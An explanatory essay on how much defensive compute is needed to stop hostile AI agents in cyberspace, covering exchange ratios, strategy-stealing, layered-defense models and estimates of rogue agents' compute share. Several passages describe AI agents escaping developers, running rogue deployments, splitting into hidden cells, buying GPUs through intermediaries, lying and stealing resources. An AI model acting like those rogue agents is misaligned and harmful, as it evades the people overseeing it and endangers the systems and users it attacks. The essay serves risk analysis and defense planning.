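# How much defensive compute it takes to stop hostile AI agents in cyberspace

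## What is an exchange ratio between attacking and defending compute?

The exchange ratio between attacking and defending compute is the amount of compute defenders must use to neutralize each unit that attackers use. Compute here is mostly inference compute, which is the computation needed to run an AI model after it has been trained. The ratio matters now because AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, can do much of the work of breaking into computers and of keeping intruders out. A hostile agent may work for criminals or a government, or it may act against everyone's wishes, including those of the people who run it. Either way, its side is likely to hold only a minority of the world's compute, and the ratio determines whether the defenders' larger share is enough to stop it. A modest defensive effort would be enough at a ratio of one half, but at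 a ratio of 50, defenders could not stop a hostile group with a twentieth of all compute even if they used all the rest.

### How an attack runs and what defenders do about it

Most attacks begin with a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. Anything a defender must protect, whether a program, a server, an account or a whole network, is called an asset. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not fixed is a zero-day. The attacker turns the flaw into an exploit, a working method of using it, which usually provides only a foothold, such as one web server or one employee's account. From there the intruder looks around, steals passwords and moves from machine to machine until they reach something valuable. They then carry out their goal, which might be copying a customer database, encrypting files for ransom or opening a circuit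 breaker. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a survey of the arguments on both sides, points out that these stages depend on one another and often recur. For instance, an attacker may scout before the first entry and again later.

Defenders can act at each of these points. Before an attack, they search their own software for the same flaws and write patches to fix them. Firewalls and access rules block unauthorized traffic. Once an attacker is inside, defenders check records of logins, processes and file transfers for anything odd, evict the attacker, and then restore machines from clean backups. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that an attacker needs to find only one critical flaw but commonly has to take several actions to complete the attack, and each action gives defenders a chance to notice.

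An AI agent uses much the same loop to do all these kinds of work with compute. Its language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and providers bill by the token. To find a flaw, the agent reads source code, guesses where a check is missing, writes an input to test the guess, runs it, reads the result and repeats the process. The loop is nearly the same when the agent searches a log file for signs of intruders or writes a patch. More compute allows more rounds of the loop, or many agents running it at once.

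The UK's AI Security Institute tested several AI models by having them attack a simulated company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take humans 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, or about $12,500 according to the essay *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026). For defense, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which AI tools identified 77% of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%.

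Computing bills of this size are fairly new. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) observes that most automated security tools have historically needed little computation. Withers worries that the best AI needs so much that defenders may be unable to afford to protect every asset with it, while attackers can still afford to aim it at one.

### Four choices that fix the number

Scholars of war have long used a similar measure, the offense-defense balance. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. An old rule of thumb for ground invasions puts this figure at about three. The exchange ratio divides the defender's cost by the attacker's instead, so it would be about one third.

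Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, also put the defender on top, and their version covers cyberattacks. Let F(A, D) be the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D, and let S* be some chosen level of success. Then

ratio-for-success = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

The exchange ratio for an outcome S* is the defender's compute divided by the least compute an attacker could use and still reach S*. At that ratio, the defender is only just holding the attacker to S*. The required ratio, R, is the exchange ratio that a particular kind of defense needs to hold. The available ratio is the defensive compute actually in use divided by the hostile compute, and a defense holds when the available ratio is at least R.

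R is undefined until someone specifies the unit, the outcome that counts as neutralized, the time period, and whether R is an average or marginal ratio.

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of what counts as "neutralized" can change the ratio, even when the attack stays the same. A company has 40 programs that face the internet. A group of hostile agents uses 100 units of compute in a month attacking one of them, and the company does not know which. If "neutralized" means no breach at all, the company has to search and patch all 40. Suppose ten units per program is enough, because the company has the source code and the attackers do not. The defense then takes 400 units, and the ratio is 4. Now suppose the company will accept an intruder on one web server as long as the customer database stays secure. Watching the four routes to the database takes 12 units each, and rebuilding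 the server takes another 12. The defense then takes 60 units, and the ratio is 0.6.

In one experiment with real agents, the defenders' clear lead over the attackers depended entirely on what counted as a successful defense. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches of a hacking game in which each of two teams defends a flawed machine while attacking the other team's identical one. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 of May 2025, and a match lasted 15 minutes. Across the 46 team entries, defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases and attackers got in in 28.3%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019). The defenders' rate falls to 23.9% if they must also have kept their service running, and to 15.2% if, in addition, no intruder got in at any time. Neither of these lower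 rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, but with only 46 entries that is weak evidence that the sides were equal. These success rates do not give an exchange ratio by themselves.

The period matters because only some defensive work lasts. If the invented example runs for a year, with the attackers using 100 units every month, each time on a different program, the company uses its 400 units in the first month and then, say, 40 a month to check changed code. Over the year it uses 840 units against the attackers' 1,200, so the ratio for "no breach" falls from 4 to 0.7. The ratio for containment stays at 0.6, since watching and rebuilding take the same amount of compute every month. Lohn adds an opposite case, in which attackers need their result during a crisis. A defense that only delays them until the crisis is over has succeeded, but it might count as a failure over a longer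 period.

Compute can be counted in chip operations, tokens or dollars, and the choice changes the ratio when the two sides run different models. A large model performs far more operations per token than a small one, and its tokens usually cost more. If the company searched with a model that was just as good per token at a fifth of the attackers' price, its first-month ratio of 4 in tokens would be 0.8 in dollars. Dollars are the natural unit for a budget, but few people know what attackers pay; Lohn mentions estimates for offensive operations that span six orders of magnitude. Theorists often avoid the problem by using abstract units. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) measures both sides in intensity of AI deployment, and converting its results into money requires a further assumption about how much deployment a budget buys.

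That leaves the choice between average and marginal. An average ratio divides all the defensive compute by all the hostile compute. A marginal ratio is the extra defense that the next hostile unit calls for. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days shows how far apart the two can lie. A system has N flaws. Attacker and defender each find a random set of them, one flaw per unit of effort, and a flaw becomes a zero-day only if the attacker finds it and the defender does not. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect

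A × (N − D) / N

zero-days. Take ten flaws, and let one expected zero-day be the most the defender will tolerate. An attacker who spends 2 units then forces the defender to spend 5, an average ratio of 2.5. An attacker who spends 5 forces the defender up to 8, an average of 1.6. Yet the step from 5 hostile units to 6 costs the defender only a third of a unit more, because by then few flaws remain for the attacker to find alone. A defender who looked at the average would badly overestimate the price of keeping up. The model does assume that no new flaws appear during the period, which is generous for software under active development.

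Bono works with the marginal ratio and gets a result less favorable to defenders. In his model, the attackers' AI both strengthens attacks and wears down existing defenses, so a defender who has deployed more has more to lose. For any given level of attack, the marginal ratio rises as defensive spending grows, whereas in the zero-day model it falls. Neither model is based on measurements. Garfinkel and Dafoe's fits defense by removing flaws, since an attacker can no longer use a flaw that the defender has also found. Bono's seems the better fit for detection, which attackers can study and learn to evade.

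### When the two sides run different models

A ratio of compute would be easiest to interpret if one unit gave the same ability to both sides. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* comes close to assuming that it does. It argues that a defender must use more tokens to discover exploits than attackers will use to carry them out. The title compares this to proof of work, in which computers in some cryptocurrencies compete by volume of calculation. As evidence, the paper cites the AI Security Institute's tests, in which the models kept making progress up to the 100-million-token limit.

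The programmer antirez replied that the analogy with proof of work is wrong. In proof of work, enough attempts are bound to succeed, but a model that examines the same code repeatedly runs out of new paths to try. After that, its intelligence limits what it can find, however large the budget. The example is a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that arises only when a missing check, a number that overflows and an unexpected branch in the code occur together. According to antirez, weak models sometimes complain about one of these pieces without understanding why the combination is dangerous, and no quantity of tokens would enable them to understand it.

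These are one programmer's informal trials on one flaw. They are also compatible with the institute's result, because a strong model may still be far from its limit at a budget where a weak one has long since reached its own. If antirez is right, though, the ratio that a defender with the weaker model needs for "no breach" is infinite for some flaws, at least as long as searching is the only defense. The ratio needed for containment may still be finite. Lohn notes that a less capable but faster model can win a race, that a cheap one can win where volume decides the outcome, and that the better model may bring no benefit on an easy task. An exchange ratio therefore applies only to a particular pair of models and kind of task, and changing the model on either side can change the ratio even if both sides' compute stays the same.

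### Standing advantages on each side

Other differences between attackers and defenders persist whatever models they run. Lohn collected them from the literature, nine in favor of each side.

Defenders design their own networks, can monitor them, and can install as much computing power there as they can afford. They can also limit the damage from an attack with backups and manual controls. An attack takes time, and where defenses are layered (defense in depth), attackers have to get past every layer. Defenders outnumber attackers and share what they learn. Attackers risk retaliation or arrest, and their actions are usually illegitimate.

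An attacker, on the other hand, needs only one success and chooses the target, the moment and the goal. Targets are easy to find because most offer services. Defenders must keep their systems working while protecting them, and they often need approval before they act. Many defenders repeat the same mistakes, for example by copying the same faulty code, and many depend on the same few components, so one compromise can spread widely.

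Lohn describes the assessments as preliminary and does not try to weigh the two lists against each other. The entries that attackers must beat all the defenses and that they need only one success are compatible, because a single campaign has to pass every layer but an attacker can run many campaigns.

The exchange ratio depends partly on whether the attacker has to work inside the defender's network. An intruder who wants AI help inside a company's network must either run a model on the company's own machines or send data to a remote server, and both can raise an alarm. The defender can use the largest model it can pay for. It loses this advantage when the attacker can work from outside, for example when searching open-source software for flaws.

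The attacker's advantage of needing only one success depends on how much the two sides' discoveries overlap. Lohn imagines a strong defending agent that has dealt with a million flaws and techniques, and a weak attacking agent that finds a thousand. If both draw at random from a common pool, the attacker gets in with any one of its thousand that is not among the defender's million. If the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one does, none of the thousand works, and the attacker needs an agent as capable as the defender's.

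## Why might holding most of the compute be enough?

The simplest reason to expect the larger side to win is that it can do whatever the smaller side does, many times over. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave this idea its usual name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines a world where unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, holds 1% of all resources, while humans, with AI of their own, hold 99%. He assumes that for any plan the unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with equal resources has a matching plan that gains about as much. Jessica Taylor had already argued that humans would keep 99% of the influence under this assumption. Her argument divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group is as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each gains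 as much influence as the AI.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof in game theory. In board games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy themselves. The proof only requires that the strategy be available to both players, not that one watch and imitate the other. Christiano uses the term in the same sense. The majority's AI does not have to spy on the hostile AI's plan, since it can run the same kind of search that produced the plan.

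Defenders can counter some cyberattacks by copying the attacker's strategy. Suppose a hostile group uses a model to search the source code of a popular mail server for flaws. A defender with the same model and the same amount of compute can run the same search and patch what it finds. A defender with 99 times the compute can search 98 other programs as well. Copying works even better for making money, because an aligned AI can follow the hostile AI's plan exactly and pay the proceeds into a different account.

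Even if this argument is right, it doesn't guarantee security. It concerns shares of influence, so it allows for a hostile group that keeps its 1% and can still black out a city. Rohin Shah, summarizing the post in a comment, adds that a majority could do better than its proportional share by coordinating to shut unaligned AIs down, which comes closer to neutralizing them.

### Where copying fails

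Christiano calls the assumption a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is a failure of alignment. If people can build capable AI but cannot make it pursue their goals, much of their 99% may serve other goals.

Several of the other failures have direct counterparts in cyberspace. Humans depend on food, clean air and living ecosystems, and an AI that does not care about these things can threaten them, although Christiano notes that AI depends on complicated infrastructure of its own. An attacker can also persuade the person an AI obeys instead of breaking the AI, and people could rule this out only by giving up most contact with others. A minority can bargain by making threats. In Christiano's example, 99% of agents want X and 1% want Y, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split. The 99% cannot do the same, because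 they would be threatening the thing they want to keep. Ransomware gangs do something similar on a small scale when they threaten a hospital's files, which the hospital values far more than they do. Reckless agents also have an advantage because they can use productive but dangerous strategies that anyone who cares about the outcome has to avoid.

A commenter on the post gave the example of two gunfighters of equal speed. One decides to copy the other's strategy, but recognizes too late that the strategy is to shoot first. Copying fails against an opponent who can eliminate you. It also fails against one who hides, because the other 99% of the world would not know it had an enemy. The commenter thought a hostile group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of winning with present technology. The commenter gave no calculation for that figure, which covers every kind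 of weapon.

Another reader answered that, under the assumption, the larger side has some strategy at least as good as the smaller side's, but that strategy need not be to wait and copy. This is logically right, but a majority that wants to strike first has to know whom to strike. Attribution, or establishing who is behind an attack, emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Compute can help with attribution, for example by sifting through logs. Until the attacker is identified, the majority can use its compute only to protect its many systems.

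Wei Dai raised a different difficulty in the comments, that an AI that defers to its users may be limited by what they understand. Christiano replied that a user who expects other agents' resources to prove more useful would want their own AI to gather the same kind. Dai answered that a human playing chess against a superhuman program can see that it is taking better positions but can't match it without handing every move to another program. For network defense, the disagreement is largely about how much users delegate to their AI. If a company makes its agent wait an hour for permission to disconnect a server, extra compute won't shorten the delay.

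### Well-behaved AI against the other kind

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is more pessimistic. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) argues that powerful, well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, roughly AIs that can do whatever people can) would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defense, people may distrust the good AGIs too much to let them act, and the good AGIs may lack resources. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity or global coordination would solve the problem. The remaining options he considers are drastic, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that humans can no longer correct.

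In a comment on an earlier essay by Byrnes, Max Ra reproduces a list of advantages that out-of-control AGIs would have. They could steal resources, lie to people and institutions, and cause blackouts or wars. They also wouldn't have to coordinate many human actors with different aims.

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) points out that the law adds to the imbalance. A hostile AI can spread to any server it can hack and pay people with stolen money. A private security firm's AI can defend its clients' systems but may have few legal options beyond them, while a police AI has to wait for a crime and stay within its own territory. Operating legally also gives defenders some advantages, including lawful access to money and staff and the cooperation of the authorities.

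Many of these handicaps are choices that a majority could reverse. For example, a government could pass a law letting its agents enter machines that a rogue agent has taken over. Distrust and legal limits affect the exchange ratio by reducing the share of compute that people are willing to hand to defensive agents and by making each unit of that compute less effective. A serious attack might change both effects quickly.

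In 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that defenders can hold off attackers if they have comparable AI. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a blog post, gives a reason why comparable AI might be necessary. Attackers and defenders both need to understand the same systems and search them for vulnerabilities, so the defending AI needs broadly all the attacker's capabilities, possibly at a higher level. The post mentions one exception, which is that programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program is free of a whole category of flaws, so nobody has to find those flaws one at a time.

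Seth Herd, commenting on otto.barten and Martin's post, accepts that defenses like Buterin's could work against AGI but calls them a stopgap. He expects them to provide months or years of extra safety before AI can strategize at a truly superhuman level. If Herd is right, the gap between the strongest hostile model and ordinary defenders' models matters more than either side's share of compute. A hostile side with a minority of compute may not have the weaker model, because an agent that escapes from a leading developer with a copy of itself starts with that developer's model.

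### How a share of compute becomes a ratio

Strategy-stealing compares resources that the two sides put to the same use, but most of the world's compute is used for other things. Christiano concedes a version of this point when he says unaligned AIs may get a one-time advantage if they care more than people do about the long-term future. In cybersecurity, the side that devotes a larger share of its compute to attack or defense gets the same kind of advantage.

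Let h be the hostile share, the fraction of all relevant compute that hostile agents control. Let f be the defense fraction, the fraction of everyone else's compute that goes to cyber defense. If all relevant compute adds up to 1, everyone else holds 1 − h and spends f(1 − h) on defense. Dividing by the hostile compute gives

available ratio = f(1 − h) / h

If attackers hold 1% of all compute (h = 1%) and everyone else spends 1% of theirs on defense (f = 1%), the ratio of defensive to hostile compute is 0.99, or about 1 to 1. The defenders' side owns 99 times as much compute as the attackers but only about matches them. Raising f to 10% gives 9.9 to 1. If h is 49% and everyone else spends everything on defense, the ratio is only 1.04 to 1, and no compute is left to run the services the defenders want to protect.

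For a defense to hold, this has to be at least the required ratio, R:

f(1 − h) / h ≥ R

Multiplying by h and collecting terms gives f ≥ h(R + f), so the largest hostile share the defense can tolerate is

h ≤ f / (R + f)

With R = 10 and f = 5%, the limit is 0.05 / 10.05, or about 0.5%. The table gives the limit for other values.

| Required ratio (R) | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 10% | f = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
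| 0.5 | 2.0% | 9.1% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

A majority of the compute is enough on its own only in the last column, and only when R is at most 1. In all other cases, the defenders need a far larger majority.

When h is small, the available ratio is close to f/h, so doubling the defense fraction helps about as much as halving the hostile share. This also makes theft of compute very damaging. If hostile agents start with 1% of compute and steal about one in every hundred chips that others own, their share doubles to 2%. At f = 10%, the available ratio then falls from 9.9 to 4.9, even though the defenders have lost only about 1% of their compute.

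The formula overstates the threat by counting all hostile compute as if it went into attacks, when rogue agents would also need some of it to earn money, manage their servers and avoid detection. It also overstates the strength of the defense, because it adds up all defensive compute as if its thousands of separate owners acted together.

### How much compute hostile agents could hold

In an online debate about AI agents that copy themselves and cover their own costs, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk doubted that rogue agents could claim 5% of the world's GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models. He thought the world could deny them access to most of the supply, and that their position would worsen as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully.

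Wijk also thought that removing the agents completely might be very hard. Many GPUs are untracked, including those in gaming computers, and agents could hire people to buy them in shops or order them through fake startups. The agents could also split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, so that finding one would not expose the rest. Others in the debate answered that a larger operation is easier to detect and that paying for compute is the step authorities could most easily block. Yet the week before, one participant had rented three servers, each with eight high-end chips, without any identity check.

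If hostile agents hold at most 5% of compute, the defenders' prospects depend heavily on R. At that ceiling, if everyone else spent 10% of their compute on defense, the available ratio of defensive to hostile compute would be 1.9. Even if they spent all of it, the ratio would be only 19.

A much smaller hostile share could still produce a steady run of attacks. According to a rough calculation in the same debate, a model of about ten terabytes spread across 20 servers with eight chips each could produce up to 15,000 tokens per second. At that speed, the 160 chips would take a little under two hours to get through 100 million tokens, the budget the AI Security Institute allowed for each attempt on its simulated company network. One such group could therefore make about a dozen attempts a day, though the comparison is loose because reading a token takes less computation than writing one. But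 160 chips are a tiny fraction of a world stock that runs into the millions. At a hostile share of a thousandth of one percent, a defense fraction of only 1% provides about 1,000 units of defense for each hostile unit, although those units may not be in the right place when an attack comes.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looks at how such a group might begin inside an AI company. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined whether the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents of that period plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to remove them. METR expected the plausible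 robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. The companies could withdraw silently and redact information about themselves, so the findings depend partly on what they were willing to share.

A small deployment that lasts can acquire more compute, and one that has spread may be difficult to remove whatever its share of compute. In a 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer judges that existing technical tools are unlikely to reliably defend against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. Using specialized AI to hunt it down is a more targeted option, but he regards this as speculative and warns that people might lose control of that AI too. Letting a rogue AI spread could raise R in the formula even if h stayed the same.

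The hostile share could also become large without anyone stealing chips. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs no more capable than humans could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated against them. Most of those AIs could be running in company-owned data centers. If they turned on their owners, the compute they run on would move from the defenders' side of the ratio to the attackers'. The defense fraction would also shrink if some of them had been guarding the network.

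## Must a defender outspend an attacker who needs only one opening?

People often expect the required ratio to be high because, as the saying goes, a defender must close every opening while an attacker needs only one. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, repeats the saying in connection with AI-run hacking and attributes the problem to the size of modern networks. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, adds that in most organizations an intruder with one foothold soon controls the rest. The saying is about how many places a defender has to guard, but the exchange ratio also depends on how much compute it takes to guard each one and whether the same work can protect several.

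### Standing, movable and copied defenses

Suppose a hostile group can aim all its compute at any one of M assets, and stopping an attack takes k units of defensive compute for each hostile unit. If defenders can't shift their compute once the attack begins, each asset needs its own defense large enough to stop the whole attack. Defenders then need kM units for each hostile unit, or 2,000 units if there are 1,000 assets and k = 2.

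If defenders can see which asset is under attack and move their compute there in time, one defense of that size is enough. The ratio then falls to k to 1, here 2 to 1, however many assets there are. Splitting the attack doesn't help the attackers, because ten attacks, each with a tenth of the compute, require ten defenses a tenth as large. DDoS mitigation companies, which absorb floods of junk traffic for their customers, pool their capacity this way.

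The ratio can fall below 1 if one fix protects every copy of the software. Suppose all 1,000 assets run the same mail server. Ten hostile groups each spend 100 units searching it, and all would find the same flaws. A defender spends 200 units to find and fix those flaws once. The groups have spent 1,000 units in total, so the ratio is 0.2, or k divided by the number of groups. If each group found different flaws, the ratio would rise back toward k.

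In the earlier example, where 1% of compute is in hostile hands, the available ratio is 9.9. That is enough for the movable defense and for the copied fix, but it would support standing defenses on only four assets.

Defenders have some control over M, because it counts the places that need separate guarding, not the machines. The company in the earlier example had 40 programs to search but only four routes to its customer database. But M can also grow faster than the network. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* argues that attackers face a bounded search while defenders face combinatorial complexity, and that better tools or staff won't remove the difference. If every pair of components needs its own check, for example, 10 components need 45 checks and 100 need 4,950. The paper's model is conceptual, and it applies only to defenses that have to cover every combination, unlike a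 firewall in front of all 100 components.

Attackers also have limited budgets. In *C2*, a message to a security mailing list, Guido (2014) objected to the defender's dilemma, arguing that attackers can't invest equally in every opportunity and so prefer techniques that work in most situations. A defender who blocks a popular technique protects many assets at once, as a copied fix does. AI may weaken this argument. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that cheap agents will attack niche and custom systems that attackers used to ignore because each one took too much manual work. A fix for one of these systems protects only that system, so the ratio for them is closer to kM.

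### How quickly can defenders move, and how long do fixes last?

A defense shared across many flaws can fall behind. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model a team that patches flaws in the order it discovers them. If new flaws appear at rate γ and the team can patch at rate μ, a discovered flaw stays open for 1/(μ − γ) on average. If eight flaws appear a week and the team can patch ten, that average is half a week. If the team can patch only nine, it doubles to a week. Attackers gather around each flaw while it is open. In the version of the model where each attacker attracts others, the expected number of successful exploits stays finite only if the attackers' numbers grow more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity, μ − γ.

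In one of the paper's numerical examples, AI speeds up both sides by the same factor, but the attackers' growth still overtakes the defenders' discovery of flaws. A pool of defenders therefore needs spare capacity at every stage, which raises the real ratio above k.

Copied fixes work best when the list of flaws is finite and a fix is permanent. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies AI systems that testers attack with prompts and documents, but its proof applies to any list of openings. Suppose there are V openings, and each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding any particular one that is still open. After ln(V/δ)/ε rounds, the chance that any remain open is at most δ. With ε = 5% and δ = 1%, a thousand openings take 231 rounds and a million take 369.

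This presumably understates the work, because a round with a 5% chance of finding each of a million openings would be much larger than a round with the same chance of finding each of a few. If the amount of testing per round stayed fixed, ε would fall as V grew, and the total work would rise slightly faster than V. The result also changes if new openings keep appearing. Majumdar and Chavan show that a defender may then close each opening eventually and still have at least one left at every moment, which is all an attacker needs. If the list of openings doesn't grow, the advantage shifts to the defender as the search continues. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in their models of invasions and zero-days, where growing investment favors attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

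### Many attempts against many layers

Most organizations have several layers of defense between the internet and what they value most, so an attacker may need more than the single opening we have assumed so far. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) examines what happens when AI makes a very large number of different attempts against these layers. Worms and botnets already attack at scale, but they repeat one technique, so a target that stops the first attempt usually stops them all. AI agents might vary every attempt.

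Lohn's first model is a blockade, in which at least one layer has to hold against every attempt. Let p be the probability that a layer fails to stop an attempt, n the number of layers, and N the number of attempts. If layers fail independently, an attempt gets through all of them with probability pⁿ and fails with probability 1 − pⁿ. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ, so the chance L of at least one breach is

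L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

When L and pⁿ are both small, this gives N ≈ L/pⁿ for the number of attempts the defense can tolerate.

Lohn sets L, the acceptable chance of a breach, at 0.001, and p, the chance that an attempt gets through any one layer, at 0.43, which describes rather poor layers. Ten of them let through about one attempt in 4,600, so the defense can face about five attempts before the chance of a breach exceeds L. Each further layer multiplies that number of attempts by 1/0.43, or about 2.3, so 20 layers are enough for about 21,000 attempts and 25 are enough for a million.

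If a layer and an attempt each cost one unit, the ratio of the defender's spending to the attackers' is about 2 with ten layers and about 0.001 with twenty. A defender with 1,000 separate assets, each behind its own twenty layers, would still spend slightly less than the attackers, 20,000 units against 21,000. On these assumptions, layers can make up for the need to guard everything, because each one multiplies the attackers' costs but adds only one unit per asset to the defender's.

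The second model, delay, doesn't need any layer to hold. Each layer takes an attacker a time τ to overcome, and defenders discover an intruder there at a constant rate λ. The chance of passing one layer unseen is e^(−λτ), so the chance of at least one breach becomes

L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))ᴺ

If defenders take as long on average to notice an intruder as the intruder takes to break a layer, λτ = 1. Defenders then need 21 layers to keep L at 0.001 against a million attempts, and 35 against a trillion. If attackers double their speed and defenders get no faster, λτ halves, and defenders need 42 layers against a million attempts.

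When AI speeds up both sides equally, λτ stays the same, but attackers fit more attempts into each month. A millionfold speedup would require about 14 more layers of defense. Lohn is unsure whether AI will change the relative speeds. Phishing has to wait for a person to open the message, and network capacity limits how fast files can be stolen. Defenders can slow attacks by requiring approval for risky actions or locking accounts, and attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

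### Attackers that learn

In both models an attacker who fails has to start again from nothing. Lohn's third model lets attackers keep what they gain. Here p is the chance that a single try breaks a layer, and a broken layer stays broken for that attacker. An attacker makes (1 − p)/p failed tries per layer on average, and n(1 − p)/p for all n layers. On each try the defender has a probability d of detecting the attacker, which leaves a probability u = 1 − d of going unseen. With Nₐ attackers,

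L = 1 − (1 − u^(n(1−p)/p))^Nₐ

If p and d are small, this is an acceptable defense only when

nd/p − ln(Nₐ) > 1

The first term is roughly the number of times defenders would detect an attacker who kept trying until it got through. The second term grows very slowly with the number of attackers, reaching 11.5 for 100,000 attackers.

Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers, each of which takes about 20 tries to break (p = 0.05), with a 5% chance of detection per try. The left side is 15 − 11.5 = 3.5. The full formula gives a 4.4% chance that at least one attacker gets through. Doubling any one of the number of layers, the tries per layer or the detection rate cuts that chance to one or two in a hundred million, while doubling the number of attackers raises it only to 8.6%.

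Thirteen layers satisfy the inequality, with a left side of 1.5, but still leave a 27% chance of a breach. Lohn therefore advises a margin of more than a few above one. The example also depends heavily on detection. If defenders notice only 1% of tries, about 5,700 of the 100,000 attackers get through the example's 15 layers. A defender who doesn't know how often it would notice an AI agent therefore can't judge its protection by counting layers.

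Two assumptions in this model favor the defender, and AI may undermine one of them. Lohn assumes that attackers don't tell each other which layers they have broken, since defenders might be listening. That is plausible for rival criminals and much less so for 100,000 agents under one controller. An earlier paper shows what sharing could do. In a model from Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, layers stay broken until defenders find and repair them, and every attacker adds to the common stock of broken layers. The defender needs more layers than

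N × (time to discover and repair) / (time to find and break)

where N is the number of attackers. If a repair takes two days and a break takes one, ten attackers call for more than 20 layers and 100,000 call for more than 200,000. Lohn compares this to whack-a-mole and considers it untenable for organizations that face many threats, unless they can slow attackers greatly and repair quickly.

The second assumption is that defenders repair everything after each detection, by resetting passwords, changing permissions and patching software. The model leaves out the compute this takes. At a 5% detection rate, an attacker makes about 20 tries before getting caught, so the 100,000 attackers make about two million tries and set off about 100,000 repairs. If one repair takes as much compute as 20 tries, the ratio of defender to attacker compute is already 1 before counting any defensive layers. Better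 detection raises this part of the ratio, because attackers then make fewer tries per repair. Lohn also leaves out a benefit to the defender, since repairing a flaw after one attack blocks every other attacker who was using it.

### When one weakness defeats every layer

The exponential growth in all these results comes from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if layers fail independently. Often they don't, because an administrator's password may open every layer, or all of them may run on an operating system with the same flaw. Suppose one attempt in a million finds such a common failure. Each attempt then has at least a one-in-a-million chance of success, so with L = 0.001 the defense tolerates at most about 1,000 attempts. The table applies this to the blockade with p = 0.43.

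| Layers | Attempts tolerated if layers fail independently | Attempts tolerated with a one-in-a-million common failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 310 | 240 |
| 20 | 21,000 | 960 |
| 25 | 1.5 million | 1,000 |
| 30 | 99 million | 1,000 |

Layers beyond the twentieth add almost no protection. The common failure hurts the defender more against the attackers that learn, because they make so many tries. If each try has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the common failure, two million tries have an 86% chance of hitting it at least once, compared with a 4.4% chance of a breach in the model without it. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and real attackers would look for the common failure on purpose.

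Lohn's 2019 paper models a milder form of dependence between layers. It multiplies pⁿ by fⁿ⁻¹, where f is above 1 if layers tend to fail together. With f = 1.5, twenty layers tolerate about ten attempts instead of 21,000. More layers still help as long as fp is below 1, so the defender can compensate by adding enough of them. Adding layers does not fix a common failure of the kind in the table, which the defender has to find and remove.

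Using the same AI model in many places could make shared failures more likely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a future in which related models write, guard and test software, and so tend to miss the same things. It draws on two experiments. Knight and Leveson had people write separate programs to one specification and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Nogueira and colleagues repeated the idea with twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. The models' programs also failed together, and combining five of them by majority vote gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have given. Both experiments measured programming errors, so they don't give a value of f for intrusion detection, but they make it hard to justify f = 1 for layers that all run on similar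 models.

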